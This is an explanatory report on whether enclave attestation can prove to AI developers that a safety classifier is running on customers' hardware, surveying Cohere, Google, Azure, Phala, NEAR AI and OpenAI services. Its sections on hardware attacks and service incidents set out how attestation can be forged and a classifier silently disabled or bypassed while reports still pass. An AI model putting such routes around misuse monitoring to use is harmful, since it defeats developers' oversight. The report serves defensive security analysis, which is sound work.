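How the proxy carries out its check depends on the processor. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* gives the details:

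| | AMD machines | Intel machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the processor's report | The customer's own proxy | Intel Trust Authority, which issues a signed token for the proxy to check |
| Who checks the GPU | NVIDIA's service | NVIDIA's service |
| How the proxy knows the report is recent | It sends a new nonce each time it fetches the enclave's key | The token expires after a few minutes |
| Where the approved values are | In signed releases, recorded in a public log | In the same releases, and registered with Intel |
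| What happens if firmware is out of date | The version should meet a minimum in the policy | The customer sees a warning, but the check can still pass |

The warning about old Intel firmware matters because such firmware may have known flaws, and a developer protecting valuable weights might prefer to refuse a machine that runs it.

Kerner found it unclear whether Cohere's service verifies the enclave only when it starts or at every request. According to Cohere, the proxy checks the enclave before each session and refuses to connect if any check fails. Every response also carries a certificate that the customer's software can verify. The Model Vault app shows the results behind a green shield, but this display isn't tied to the connection that carried a particular prompt, and Cohere tells customers not to rely on it. A developer checking a bank's machine should likewise not rely on a status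 page from the bank, and should request a signed report instead.

Cohere's attestation pages mention neither a safety classifier nor any reporting of misuse to Cohere. A classifier would fit the design fairly well. Measured boot alone wouldn't stop an operator from starting an unapproved program later, but the enclave runs only programs on an approved list. On AMD machines, one protected register covers both this list and the virtual machine's settings. If Cohere put a classifier on the list and its blocking threshold in the settings, removing the classifier or raising the threshold would change the register's value, and the proxy would refuse to connect.

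In that case, though, the customer's proxy would detect the classifier's removal. The customer might be the one who wanted it removed, so Cohere would also need its own check.

Cohere keeps some power over the service, because whoever operates the machines can stop them and see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they call. Cohere could therefore cut off a customer or notice a sudden surge in requests, but it would know very little about what the customer was doing.

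### Is Cohere's serving code public yet?

Cohere's documentation describes the virtual machine image, the list of permitted programs and the model-serving software as open source and reproducibly built. But Kerner's article on the launch reports that Cohere "plans on making the full serving stack" open source, so that auditors can confirm the stack doesn't log or leak data.

Cohere may have published the code after the launch, or the documentation may describe parts of the system that were already open. A customer can find out by trying to rebuild the software.

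Customers can already check which rules the proxy applied on an AMD machine. The attestation result includes a hash of the policy file, which customers can compare with a hash they compute from the file Cohere published. If the hashes differ, the proxy used a different policy.

### Confidential machines from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

A company can also rent a confidential machine and install its own software. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes several such products from Google Cloud, including a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. In June 2026, Google was previewing this machine in every region that has the ordinary version.

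Google has also published open-source software for encrypting prompts. One part runs in the customer's application and the other in the model server inside the enclave. The two parts set up an encrypted connection only after attestation. With this software, a company that rents the machine doesn't have to build its own version of Cohere's proxy.

Google's Confidential Space is more relevant to a developer. It lets several organisations combine sensitive data in one enclave while hiding each one's data from the others, the program's operator and Google. The organisations release their encryption keys only to an approved program. In principle, a developer could contribute the weights and a bank could contribute the prompts, and both could approve only a program that includes a safety classifier. Google promotes the service for joint data analysis and machine learning in fields such as health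 care and finance. Lugani and Narjala don't mention misuse monitoring.

Confidential Space now supports H100 GPUs, and Intel Trust Authority can check its reports. Using Intel's service would remove one weakness of the August 2026 test of Gemini, in which Google's own services verified the attestation of Google's enclave.

The AMD machines in Cohere's service are Azure confidential virtual machines. The AMD chip measures a layer of Microsoft's Azure firmware called the paravisor, which then provides a virtual security chip. That virtual chip holds the registers for the operating system, the permitted programs and the settings. AMD's signature therefore covers most of the software only indirectly, through Microsoft's firmware.

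Although Cohere counts the cloud company among the untrusted parties, the customer still has to trust Azure's paravisor to record the measurements correctly. The customer can check that the paravisor is an approved version, and doesn't have to trust Azure's staff or hypervisor.

### Smaller providers

Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Phala sell access to models that run in enclaves. Phala offers only these models, and uses attestation as evidence that it keeps its promise of zero data retention. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that public logs keep old attestation certificates, so an outside auditor can still find out what ran on a given day.

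Such a record would help a developer that could visit a customer's site only occasionally. If the log had no gaps, the developer could check whether the customer had run a version without the classifier at any point in past months.

Volunteers and small companies do much of the checking. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July 2026. Miller, who has also audited such services, knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers use, a 2025 audit of dstack, a component that NEAR AI and Phala share. Both companies reported security incidents in November 2026, so public code and valid certificates don't guarantee a safe service.

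Phala has also tried to make checking simpler. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, the customer receives an attestation report for Phala's gateway, a signed receipt, and a reference to the attested session of the company running the model. One verification tool covers seven providers, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI. A common format could also help a developer that had to check its models on many companies' machines.

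Tinfoil advertises "Provable Zero Data Retention" and enclaves that span several GPUs. It has done more than most to involve developers, by working with Red Hat on two-way checks and inviting proposals of safeguards for other companies' enclaves. Neither effort is yet a product that reports on a classifier.

Attestation alone implies little about safety. Phala, for example, lists a model called GLM 5.3 Uncensored. Customers could use a valid certificate for that model to confirm that their prompts were private and that they were using the model they had chosen, but the certificate would not reassure a developer worried about misuse.

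### The main model APIs in the September feasibility study

*Beyond Training*, the September 2026 survey that rated attested inference "near-term", examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS documented as of 22 May 2026. Google and AWS offered enclaves as infrastructure, but customers using Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock couldn't choose to have the model run in an enclave and receive proof that it did. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document confidential inference for their APIs.

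A customer could rent an enclave and run an open model in it, but couldn't get the same protection for the best closed models through their usual APIs. The survey attributes this to product decisions, since the technology was ready. "Near-term" is the second of the survey's four ratings. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference received the third, which means roughly five to ten years of further work.

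Samar Ansari, who wrote the survey, rates output filtering separately, as already deployable. All the companies studied have some form of it. Ansari doesn't rate a filter that runs inside an attested enclave.

The survey considers how well each of its twenty methods would hold up against twelve kinds of opponent, from ordinary users to states that run the model themselves. Enclave attestation is adequate against two of them, partly effective against six, inadequate against one and not applicable to the other three. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model.

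The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty methods and agreed with Ansari on five. Ansari expects certificates for individual outputs to need five to ten years of research. Cohere, which the survey doesn't cover, already attaches a certificate to every response, but describes it as proof of the policy, processor, GPU and software. That may be easier to provide than proof that a particular answer came from a particular prompt.

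### OpenAI's test of Private Inference

Part of the survey was out of date within three weeks, when OpenAI introduced Private Intelligence at its developer conference on 29 September. Private Intelligence combines Private Safety Processing with Private Inference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the customer test of Private Inference on 25 November.

Faisal reports that OpenAI lists the service as an alpha, an early test version, and offers a preview through its API. Other companies can register their interest. OpenAI is adding confidential computing capacity for a wider release but has given no date. It had not published a price either, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

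The survey's estimate of two to three years may therefore be too long, at least for a first product. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gave about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private clouds by mid-2027. OpenAI's test makes an OpenAI launch by then look fairly likely. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead leaves the stored data in the customer's own account.

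The reports on the test don't explain which code outsiders can read, whether they can rebuild it, or whether the safety software runs inside the attested hardware. If the safety software did run there, customers could check that OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a risk. The same software could later be useful on a machine that a customer controls.

### Could any of these services report to a developer?

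In the table below, "not documented" means that the company's own attestation pages don't mention the point, and "not reported" means only that outside accounts such as Miller's don't cover it.

| Service | Who can check the attestation | Public code | Reproducible builds | Safety check inside the enclave | Signal to the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | User's device | Some security-critical parts | Not fully, in late 2025 | Fraud check; no classifier reported | Not reported |
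| Google Private AI Compute | User's device | None, as of June 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta Private Processing | User's device | Not reported | Not fully, in late 2025 | Output Guard, for message summaries | Not reported |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Customer's proxy, with Intel's help on Intel machines | Open, according to Cohere; full serving code still planned at launch, according to Kerner | Yes, according to Cohere | Not documented | Not documented |
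| Google Cloud confidential machines | Customer, or Intel on its behalf | Prompt encryption software | Depends on the installed software | Depends on the installed software | Depends on the installed software |
| Azure confidential machines, as Cohere uses them | Cohere's customer | Some platform components are closed | Not reported | Depends on the installed software | Depends on the installed software |
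| Tinfoil | Customer | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| NEAR AI | Customer and outside auditors | Open source | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Phala | Customer and outside auditors | Open source | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI Private Inference (alpha) | Outsiders, according to OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Unclear; Private Safety Processing runs alongside | Category and severity, through Private Safety Processing |

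The last column is mostly empty partly because of who runs each service. Meta and OpenAI operate their own systems and already know what software they installed. The smaller providers mostly serve models whose weights anyone can download. The developers of those models have no key to withhold, so they couldn't require a classifier even if they received an attestation report.

Attestation is more useful to a developer when its private software runs on someone else's machines, and two of these services come close to this. Cohere runs its models on Azure. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it will use Intel and NVIDIA enclaves and an open-source host system that the two companies built together. Both Cohere and Apple have reason to check the host's machines, but the host is a large cloud company, not a customer that might want to remove a safety classifier.

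## How do hardware attacks weaken attestation?

An attestation report is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves on Intel and AMD servers, in one case with $10 of equipment.

Some of these attacks let an attacker read data inside an enclave. On a cloud company's machine, this mainly harms the customer, because it exposes the prompts. Other attacks give the attacker a signing key or make the processor sign a false measurement. Suppose a bank runs the altered model server from the earlier example, whose measurement is 2e64. The bank could send the developer a forged report with the expected measurement, c87b. The developer would then conclude that its classifier was running and release the key to the model's weights.

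When the bank owns the machine, an attack that only reads data can harm the developer just as much. The bank already owns the prompts, so the risk is to the developer's weights. The bank has the encrypted weights on its own disks, so it might only have to read the short key that decrypts them. It could then run the model elsewhere without the classifier, and the developer could not take the weights back.

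### Attacks that need access to the server

On servers, the encryption that protects an enclave's memory has two weaknesses. The same data in the same place always gives the same encrypted value, so someone who watches the connection between the processor and its memory can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out what they are. The processor also doesn't check whether the data it reads back is the latest version. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers didn't have these weaknesses, but they supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up the stronger protection to support one terabyte of encrypted memory on servers.

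Most of the physical attacks use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module. The table compares the main attacks, including some that need only software. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory. The price for BadRAM comes from SecurityWeek, and the price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the university where researchers developed it. The price for WireTap comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

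| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory modules, or software alone in some cases | $10 | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Physical access | Under $1,000 | A signing key, and so forged reports |
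| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Intel: a signing key. AMD: secret keys from programs inside the enclave |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 | Outdated data in protected memory; on TDX, also the enclave's data and forged measurements |
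| StackWarp (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | None | Changes to data or to the order in which a program runs |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | The secret behind the chip's signing keys |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | None | Access to protected memory, and forged reports |
| SKYFALL (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | None | Data from inside the enclave |

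TEE.fail is particularly serious for a developer because Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign reports for software that ran without any protection. According to the Ritual engineer, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts.

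The researchers also got past NVIDIA's check, apparently without breaking into a GPU. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own and ran the GPU work unprotected. One program they tested was a language-model front end built on dstack, which NEAR AI and Phala both use. A developer could therefore receive a valid GPU report and a forged processor report, and have no reason to doubt either.

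*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack even closer to what a dishonest customer would need. Its device takes minutes to install and, unlike earlier devices for DDR5, doesn't slow the memory down. Once it is installed, the attacker works entirely through software. On Intel TDX, attackers can start an altered virtual machine of their own and obtain a valid attestation report with the measurement of a legitimate one. Intel offers a stronger memory protection setting that stops DDRop from reading another customer's virtual machine, but not from forging this report.

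### Attacks that need only software

A dishonest administrator at a cloud company could use the software attacks without physical access to the server. In the Mior attack, the host interferes with the processor's internal connections as the machine starts, so some memory protections are never set up. The host can then read and change an enclave's memory or forge valid attestation reports, according to XCA's *Mior* (2026). An earlier attack called Fabricked exploited the same internal connections.

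SKYFALL is one of the attacks that read data. It lets the host's software recover information that an enclave has left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip. *SKYFALL* reports that AMD has assigned the flaw a vulnerability number, CVE-2026-40671. The attack would threaten a customer's prompts in a cloud company's data centre, but it does not produce a false attestation report by itself.

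A host can use StackWarp to divert a program inside the enclave from its normal execution path. The host might be able to make the model server skip its classifier this way. The launch measurement would still be correct, because the server's files would not have changed.

BadFuse undermines the usual remedy for a stolen key, which is to update the firmware. On AMD processors, each firmware version has its own signing key. The chip derives these keys from a secret root seed by hashing it repeatedly:

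$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

In simplified form, firmware version 20 receives $s_{20}$. It can compute $s_{19}$ by hashing it once more, but it can't reverse the hash to find $s_{21}$. An attacker who breaks into version 20 therefore can't sign reports as version 21, and a developer that accepts only reports from version 21 is safe from this attack.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from an EPYC Milan processor, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every firmware version, including future ones, so the developer can't distinguish a patched Milan machine from a compromised one.

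AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack first exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This is unconvincing, because AMD introduced separate keys for each firmware version so that a flaw in old firmware could not harm people who rely on new firmware. A developer could refuse Milan processors, but many customers may still own them.

### What chip makers leave out

According to KU Leuven, Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. But for the interposer attacks, AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its earlier position, which also covered WireTap and Battering RAM, that such attacks are out of scope.

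NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model. Its design is hard for outsiders to assess, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct details that NVIDIA's documents describe only briefly or not at all.

The exclusion is reasonable for a guarded data centre. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical controls, according to the Ritual engineer's essay. An intruder would have to bring in a device, attach it to the right server and leave without anyone noticing or reporting it. De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud company. They note that a technician could install the device, a supplier could plant one during shipping, or a government could demand access.

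A bank that owns the server faces none of these obstacles. It can attach a device openly, try again if the first attempt fails, and control the host's software as well. Unless the developer accepts reports only from particular chips, the bank could also leave that server alone, buy a second one of the same type, extract its signing key and use it to forge reports. One success might be enough, since the developer cannot recall the weights after releasing the key that decrypts them.

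How much these attacks matter depends on whom the developer wants to guard against. An intruder with an employee's stolen password normally can't touch the server or control its host software, so attestation could still help confirm that the classifier is screening that intruder's requests. An ordinary bank has little reason to risk its contract and reputation by cheating. But a developer that suspects the bank's management would be relying on those deterrents more than on the hardware.

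### If a chip maker's keys leaked

All of these attacks target individual machines. A failure at the chip maker could affect every machine it has sold, because the maker uses its root key to certify the key in each chip.

A thief who steals one processor's key can forge reports only in that processor's name, and the developer can block the processor after learning of the theft. A thief who steals the maker's root key could certify new keys and produce valid reports for processors that don't exist. The thief could presumably also impersonate a processor that the developer had specifically approved. The developer couldn't reliably tell real reports from false ones, and would probably have to stop accepting all reports from that maker's processors.

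Governments might also be able to force a chip maker to cooperate. A US national security letter demands records and forbids the recipient to reveal the demand. The US government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, which suggests that one could make Intel or AMD hand over the keys of particular processors. This assumes that the companies keep the necessary secrets. The essay describes this as almost certain but also as speculation. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, also describes the chip maker as knowing either the signing key or the secret it is derived from.

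The government would need both the chip's keys and the cloud company's help to read a bank's prompts in that company's data centre. A government customer would already control the machine, so the keys alone might be enough to fake a report about the classifier. Attestation is least dependable as a check on a US government customer, such as the Pentagon, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies.

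The same essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, describing a more modest purpose for the technology: "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". By that standard, enclaves can be worth using even if a determined government could defeat them. But the standard concerns the customer's privacy, while the developer needs a report it can believe.

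Gloria Z mentions two ways to reduce dependence on one company. Several organisations could each hold a key, so that no single one could vouch for a false report. A chip could also derive its identity from tiny random differences from manufacturing, so the maker would never have to create or store a secret for it. Gloria Z still considers key provenance one of the problems without a settled solution.

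### Which countermeasures would help?

Several countermeasures exist, but most of them are more useful in a cloud company's data centre than in the customer's building.

| Countermeasure | Available today | Value when the customer owns the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware updates and revocation | Yes | High against most software attacks, low against attacks on the memory connection |
| Proof of which organisation holds the machine | Partly, from some cloud companies and Intel | Low if the customer provides the proof, higher if a neutral data centre does |
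| Inspection of the hardware | Yes, at Apple | Moderate, if the customer allows unannounced visits |
| Routing that prevents targeting | Yes, at Apple | None |
| Open chip designs | Partly, for some security chips | Moderate against hidden flaws, low against physical attacks |

AMD responded to the StackWarp attack with updates that raised the security version in the signed report, so a developer can recognise an unpatched machine and refuse it. The developer has to enforce the refusal itself, because a service might warn about old firmware without rejecting the machine, as Cohere's does on Intel machines.

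Intel has indicated that a microcode update (new low-level instructions for the processor) cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips, and Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for better hardware, partly because Intel abandoned its stronger encryption for speed. A chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone reports the theft, and a customer that had taken the key from its own server would have no reason to report it.

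An ordinary attestation report identifies the software a machine runs, but not where the machine is or who holds it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research that exploits this gap to redirect a connection to a compromised machine. The Ritual engineer gives another example: Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so someone could run it in a basement and obtain an Intel report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. Microsoft Azure and AWS add their own signatures, and Google was working on something similar when the engineer wrote the essay.

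Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, would let any organisation vouch for its machines. Every processor has a unique identification number, and the organisation signs a certificate containing the number of each processor it owns. The developer checks that the number in the certificate matches the one in the attestation report. A key stolen from another server fails the check because it belongs to a processor with a different number. In tests of the prototype, this added about five milliseconds.

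There are several alternatives:

- AMD lets registered cloud companies sign reports with a special key, but only for AMD processors and apparently not for other organisations.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign for its machines, but they cover only Intel's enclaves.
- *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links the enclave to a separate security chip or a virtual version of one in the data centre. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds.
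- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of where machines are. Its members may have to witness a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry.

Sakurai suggests that a financial institution could issue its own certificates. This might reassure the institution's clients, but a developer checking a bank would rely on the bank's word. TEE Anchor also assumes that an attacker can't touch the organisation's machines, which is untrue if the organisation is the attacker. A list of approved chips would still prevent the bank from using a key from a spare server, so the bank would have to tamper with a machine on the list.

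The proof would be more reliable if the bank kept its private deployment in a neutral data centre. Under Intel's system, the data centre's operator could sign for the machines it houses. The developer would then rely on the operator to keep the bank's staff from attaching a device. Some customers could accept this, but it would not suit one that wants an air-gapped machine in its own building.

Apple X-rays and photographs its server boards, which could reveal an interposer planted at the factory or during shipping. Apple owns the servers it inspects, but a developer would need the customer's permission to enter the building. A device like DDRop's takes minutes to install, so a dishonest customer could probably remove it before a planned visit.

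The outside relays in Apple's system make it hard to direct a chosen person's prompts to a compromised server, so an attacker who controlled one server would see only the requests that happened to arrive there. This protects users from a dishonest host, but it doesn't help a developer whose customer wants to send all its own requests to a server without a classifier.

**Open designs.** Projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square publish designs for security chips, some of which are already in products such as Chromebooks. Publication lets outsiders look for flaws before an attacker finds them. AMD does not document how it protects its root seed, so Shen and Qin had to work it out by studying the finished chip. Gloria Z considers open hardware the best way forward, but notes that manufacturing and supply chains remain opaque. Even a fully open processor would be vulnerable to a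 customer who attached a device to the memory, unless the design also included stronger encryption.

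## How have enclave services failed while the hardware held?

Most AI providers can only promise to keep prompts private. In November 2026, the security company Dragos published evidence that several had broken that promise or lost control of their systems. Its researchers had sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services since July, each containing a unique web link and fake AWS keys for an empty account. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, calls these planted secrets canary tokens. Anyone who used one revealed which prompt had leaked.

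Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, found break-ins at three providers. The first began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest case, in which an intruder copied every bait prompt that reached one provider during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of those prompts before they reached a model, so the intruder was copying traffic where it first arrived and almost certainly took real customers' prompts too. Some stolen prompts carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag, which Moore said doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

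Other leaks happened without a break-in. Some sellers on an AI marketplace offered the lowest prices for models and logged whatever customers sent. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the bait prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". The lab received prompts for its models even when the researchers sent them through US resellers.

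Security work can break a ZDR promise. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, cites the Chinese developer MiniMax's admission that its security system saved links from prompts, including those in ZDR requests, and opened them later. Kang also cites the software company Notion's disclosure that its provider Fireworks AI had kept data despite a ZDR contract.

Many of the potential victims use OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to other companies' models. On 22 November, OpenRouter removed three providers and took 125 endpoints off its zero-data-retention (ZDR) list (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of the 125 were removed only as a precaution, and that each must pass validation before it returns to the list. OpenRouter is also adapting the bait-prompt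 method for regular use and tracing where providers forward requests.

OpenRouter had not said which three providers it removed by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller writes that they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter links to public notices from Novita, Phala and Together, but some affected providers have not published one.

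The study is strong evidence that a ZDR label is unreliable, and much weaker evidence about enclaves. Phala runs all its models in enclaves, and Miller points out that enclave providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so even one case out of three is more than their share of traffic would predict. But three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the bait reveals a theft only if the thief uses it.

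### Phala's two incidents

Miller thinks Phala's enclaves should have stopped the intruder, but the breached server was running in a development mode that bypassed their protection. The intruder also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. Steve Phillips, an open-source programmer, had earlier reported cases of Phala's live traffic passing through software left in development mode. The incident lost Phala business from OpenRouter, which had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after 11 November.

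Phala had already suffered a different kind of failure in the summer. Its *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker was able to change the start-up scripts of other customers' confidential virtual machines because part of Phala's management interface did not check who owned a machine. The new scripts copied passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker. Because the scripts ran inside the enclave with full privileges, encrypting its memory did not stop them.

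The attacker compromised about 100 machines, while the hardware, the attestation chain and Phala's key service stayed intact. About 16 hours after the first confirmed change, a customer noticed something odd before Phala's own monitoring did. Phala fixed the flaw an hour later. An AI coding assistant had helped write the faulty code, which passed the tests because it worked normally for legitimate users. The attacker had found targets partly through public attestation data, a small drawback of letting outsiders check a service.

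### A flaw inside NEAR AI's enclave

In November, an intruder got into NEAR AI's live enclave through a weakness in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could run code on one server and could have watched the requests that server was processing on 8 November, including confidential ones.

From there, the intruder reached other parts of NEAR AI's infrastructure and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the enclaves. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored conversations from its chat service. It has since fixed SGLang on all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the flaw to SGLang's maintainers.

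Miller traces the break-in to two further mistakes. SGLang's administrator functions are meant to be protected by a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. NEAR AI's proxy should still have blocked outsiders from using these functions, but a bug let a request through.

Public code nearly prevented this. teemoon, the app company that reviews NEAR AI's images, reported in August that the functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. In its account of the incident, teemoon admits that its audits "recorded the open door". But it missed the bug in the proxy and did not realise that one of the functions could run an attacker's code.

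Volunteers also overlooked a weakness at Venice, which resells enclave services from companies such as NEAR AI. A customer's request includes a key that the enclave uses to encrypt its answer. In Venice's system, that key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it every time. An insider or intruder at Venice could therefore substitute another key and read the answers. The researcher KTibow reported this in November 2026, after four reviews of the same code, including Miller's, had missed it. Miller does not report any known theft.

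### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

Meta had the security company Trail of Bits audit Private Processing, its enclave system for AI features in WhatsApp, before launch. Six consultants did the work in early 2025, according to CyberInsider (2026), and the results became public in April 2026. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

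Some of the most serious problems came from an incomplete measurement. The enclave read a settings file after recording the measurement. A dishonest Meta employee could have used this file to load malicious code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation report. The measurement also left out the tables, supplied by the host, that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The host could have used them to describe a fake device and give it access to protected memory.

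Meta now rejects dangerous settings and limits the characters a setting may contain. It also added a bootloader that checks the hardware tables, so that tampering with them changes the measurement.

The reports also contained neither a timestamp nor a nonce from the user's phone, so the phone could not check that a report was fresh. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and encryption keys, then used them on a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta now ties each report to a single connection.

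Phones also accepted the firmware's own statement of which security updates it had. Compromised firmware could misreport this, so phones now check the statement against a certificate from AMD. Another finding was that an attestation report could come from a machine that wasn't Meta's. Meta added controls on which processors to trust, and now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in external logs.

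Trail of Bits rated two more gaps as high severity. Servers that ran language models on GPUs did not check the GPUs' own attestation reports, and outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's image. Meta has made progress toward reproducible builds, but Trail of Bits still considers full reproducibility difficult.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons in the audit report. CyberInsider overstates this when it reports that Meta addressed every issue before release.

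In a separate audit of the same system, NCC Group (2025) reported 21 findings. One was that the host could have given the enclave extra network connections through which private data might leave. NCC Group concluded that outsiders could verify the system fully only if every file and program were open source and covered by attestation.

### What a valid report can miss

A valid attestation report identifies the measured code, but it does not show that the code is correct, that the measurement covers everything that affects the code, or that the code is configured as intended. Kang and colleagues found this problem repeatedly when they audited six enclave systems for AI, and they identified nine recurring kinds of failure. They report that in some cases a customer's check could pass even though the service used a different model, or without evidence that the processor and the GPU had worked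 on the same request.

The name of a check's result can mislead people too. In a security update, Phala acknowledged that users could misunderstand a result called "event_log_verified". The check confirmed that the recorded hashes were consistent, but not that the recorded events were acceptable. A developer who saw "verified" might wrongly assume that someone had judged the settings.

If similar failures occurred in a private deployment, they could affect a developer's safety checks as follows:

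| Failure | Why attestation might not reveal it | Possible effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Phala's development mode | The report may not cover the mode | The server runs without protections the developer believes are on |
| Phala's start-up scripts | The approved measurement may not cover the script | A script turns off the classifier or copies secrets before the model server starts |
| NEAR AI's model server | The attack happens after launch | Someone disables the classifier or copies the weights while the launch measurement stays the same |
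| Venice's answer key | The enclave is genuine, but its message can go to the wrong reader | Someone reads safety signals sent the same way |
| WhatsApp's unmeasured settings | The enclave reads them after the measurement | The customer loads code that makes the classifier approve everything |
| WhatsApp's old reports | The report was once true | One break-in lets the customer claim indefinitely that the classifier is running |
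| WhatsApp's unchecked GPUs | The processor's report is valid by itself | The weights or the classifier may be on an unprotected GPU |

Suppose the bank's model server has the approved measurement c87b and blocks answers that score above 0.80. The measurement covers the threshold, but if the bank could load other code that changes every score to zero, the server would block nothing and the developer would still receive c87b.

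The bank would also start with far more access than the intruders had. It controls the network around its own server, so it could reach a forgotten administrator function without finding a bug in a proxy. It writes its own start-up scripts, so it could change them without Phala's faulty management interface. A developer would therefore have to treat every setting the bank can alter as a possible way around the classifier, and either include that setting in the measurement or have the enclave reject unsafe values.

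Attestation still has some value after such a failure. If a developer's model server had the same flaw as NEAR AI's, the developer could use the measurement to identify the machines that ran the faulty version and refuse to release keys to them.

### Which remedies are available?

Professional audits work, as the WhatsApp findings show, but they are rare among the smaller providers. NEAR AI and Phala share software called dstack. zkSecurity's 2025 *Audit of dstack* covered basic libraries and the files that make up the enclave image, and Phala promptly addressed the findings. But an audit with that scope would probably have missed NEAR AI's problem, which was in the model server and its proxy, and one of Phala's, which was in a dashboard.

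Trail of Bits also recommends negative testing, in which engineers deliberately supply bad settings or make a component misbehave. A negative test would check what happens when someone removes a classifier's file or sends an old attestation report, while an ordinary test confirms that the classifier blocks a dangerous prompt. Phala now has automated tests that try to reach one customer's machines from another customer's account, which would have caught the flaw behind its summer incident.

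A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. Miller knows of no private inference provider whose bounty covers this software. Volunteers report problems without payment, but the reviews of NEAR AI and Venice suggest that these volunteers need more time or help. A bounty would be a fairly cheap way to provide it.

The internet company Cloudflare already keeps public logs for WhatsApp of signed enclave images and of hashes of the prompts that Meta gives its language models, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). Trail of Bits noted that this arrangement depends on one central party being honest, and that the logged versions did not expire, so a developer would still have to withdraw approval of old classifiers itself.

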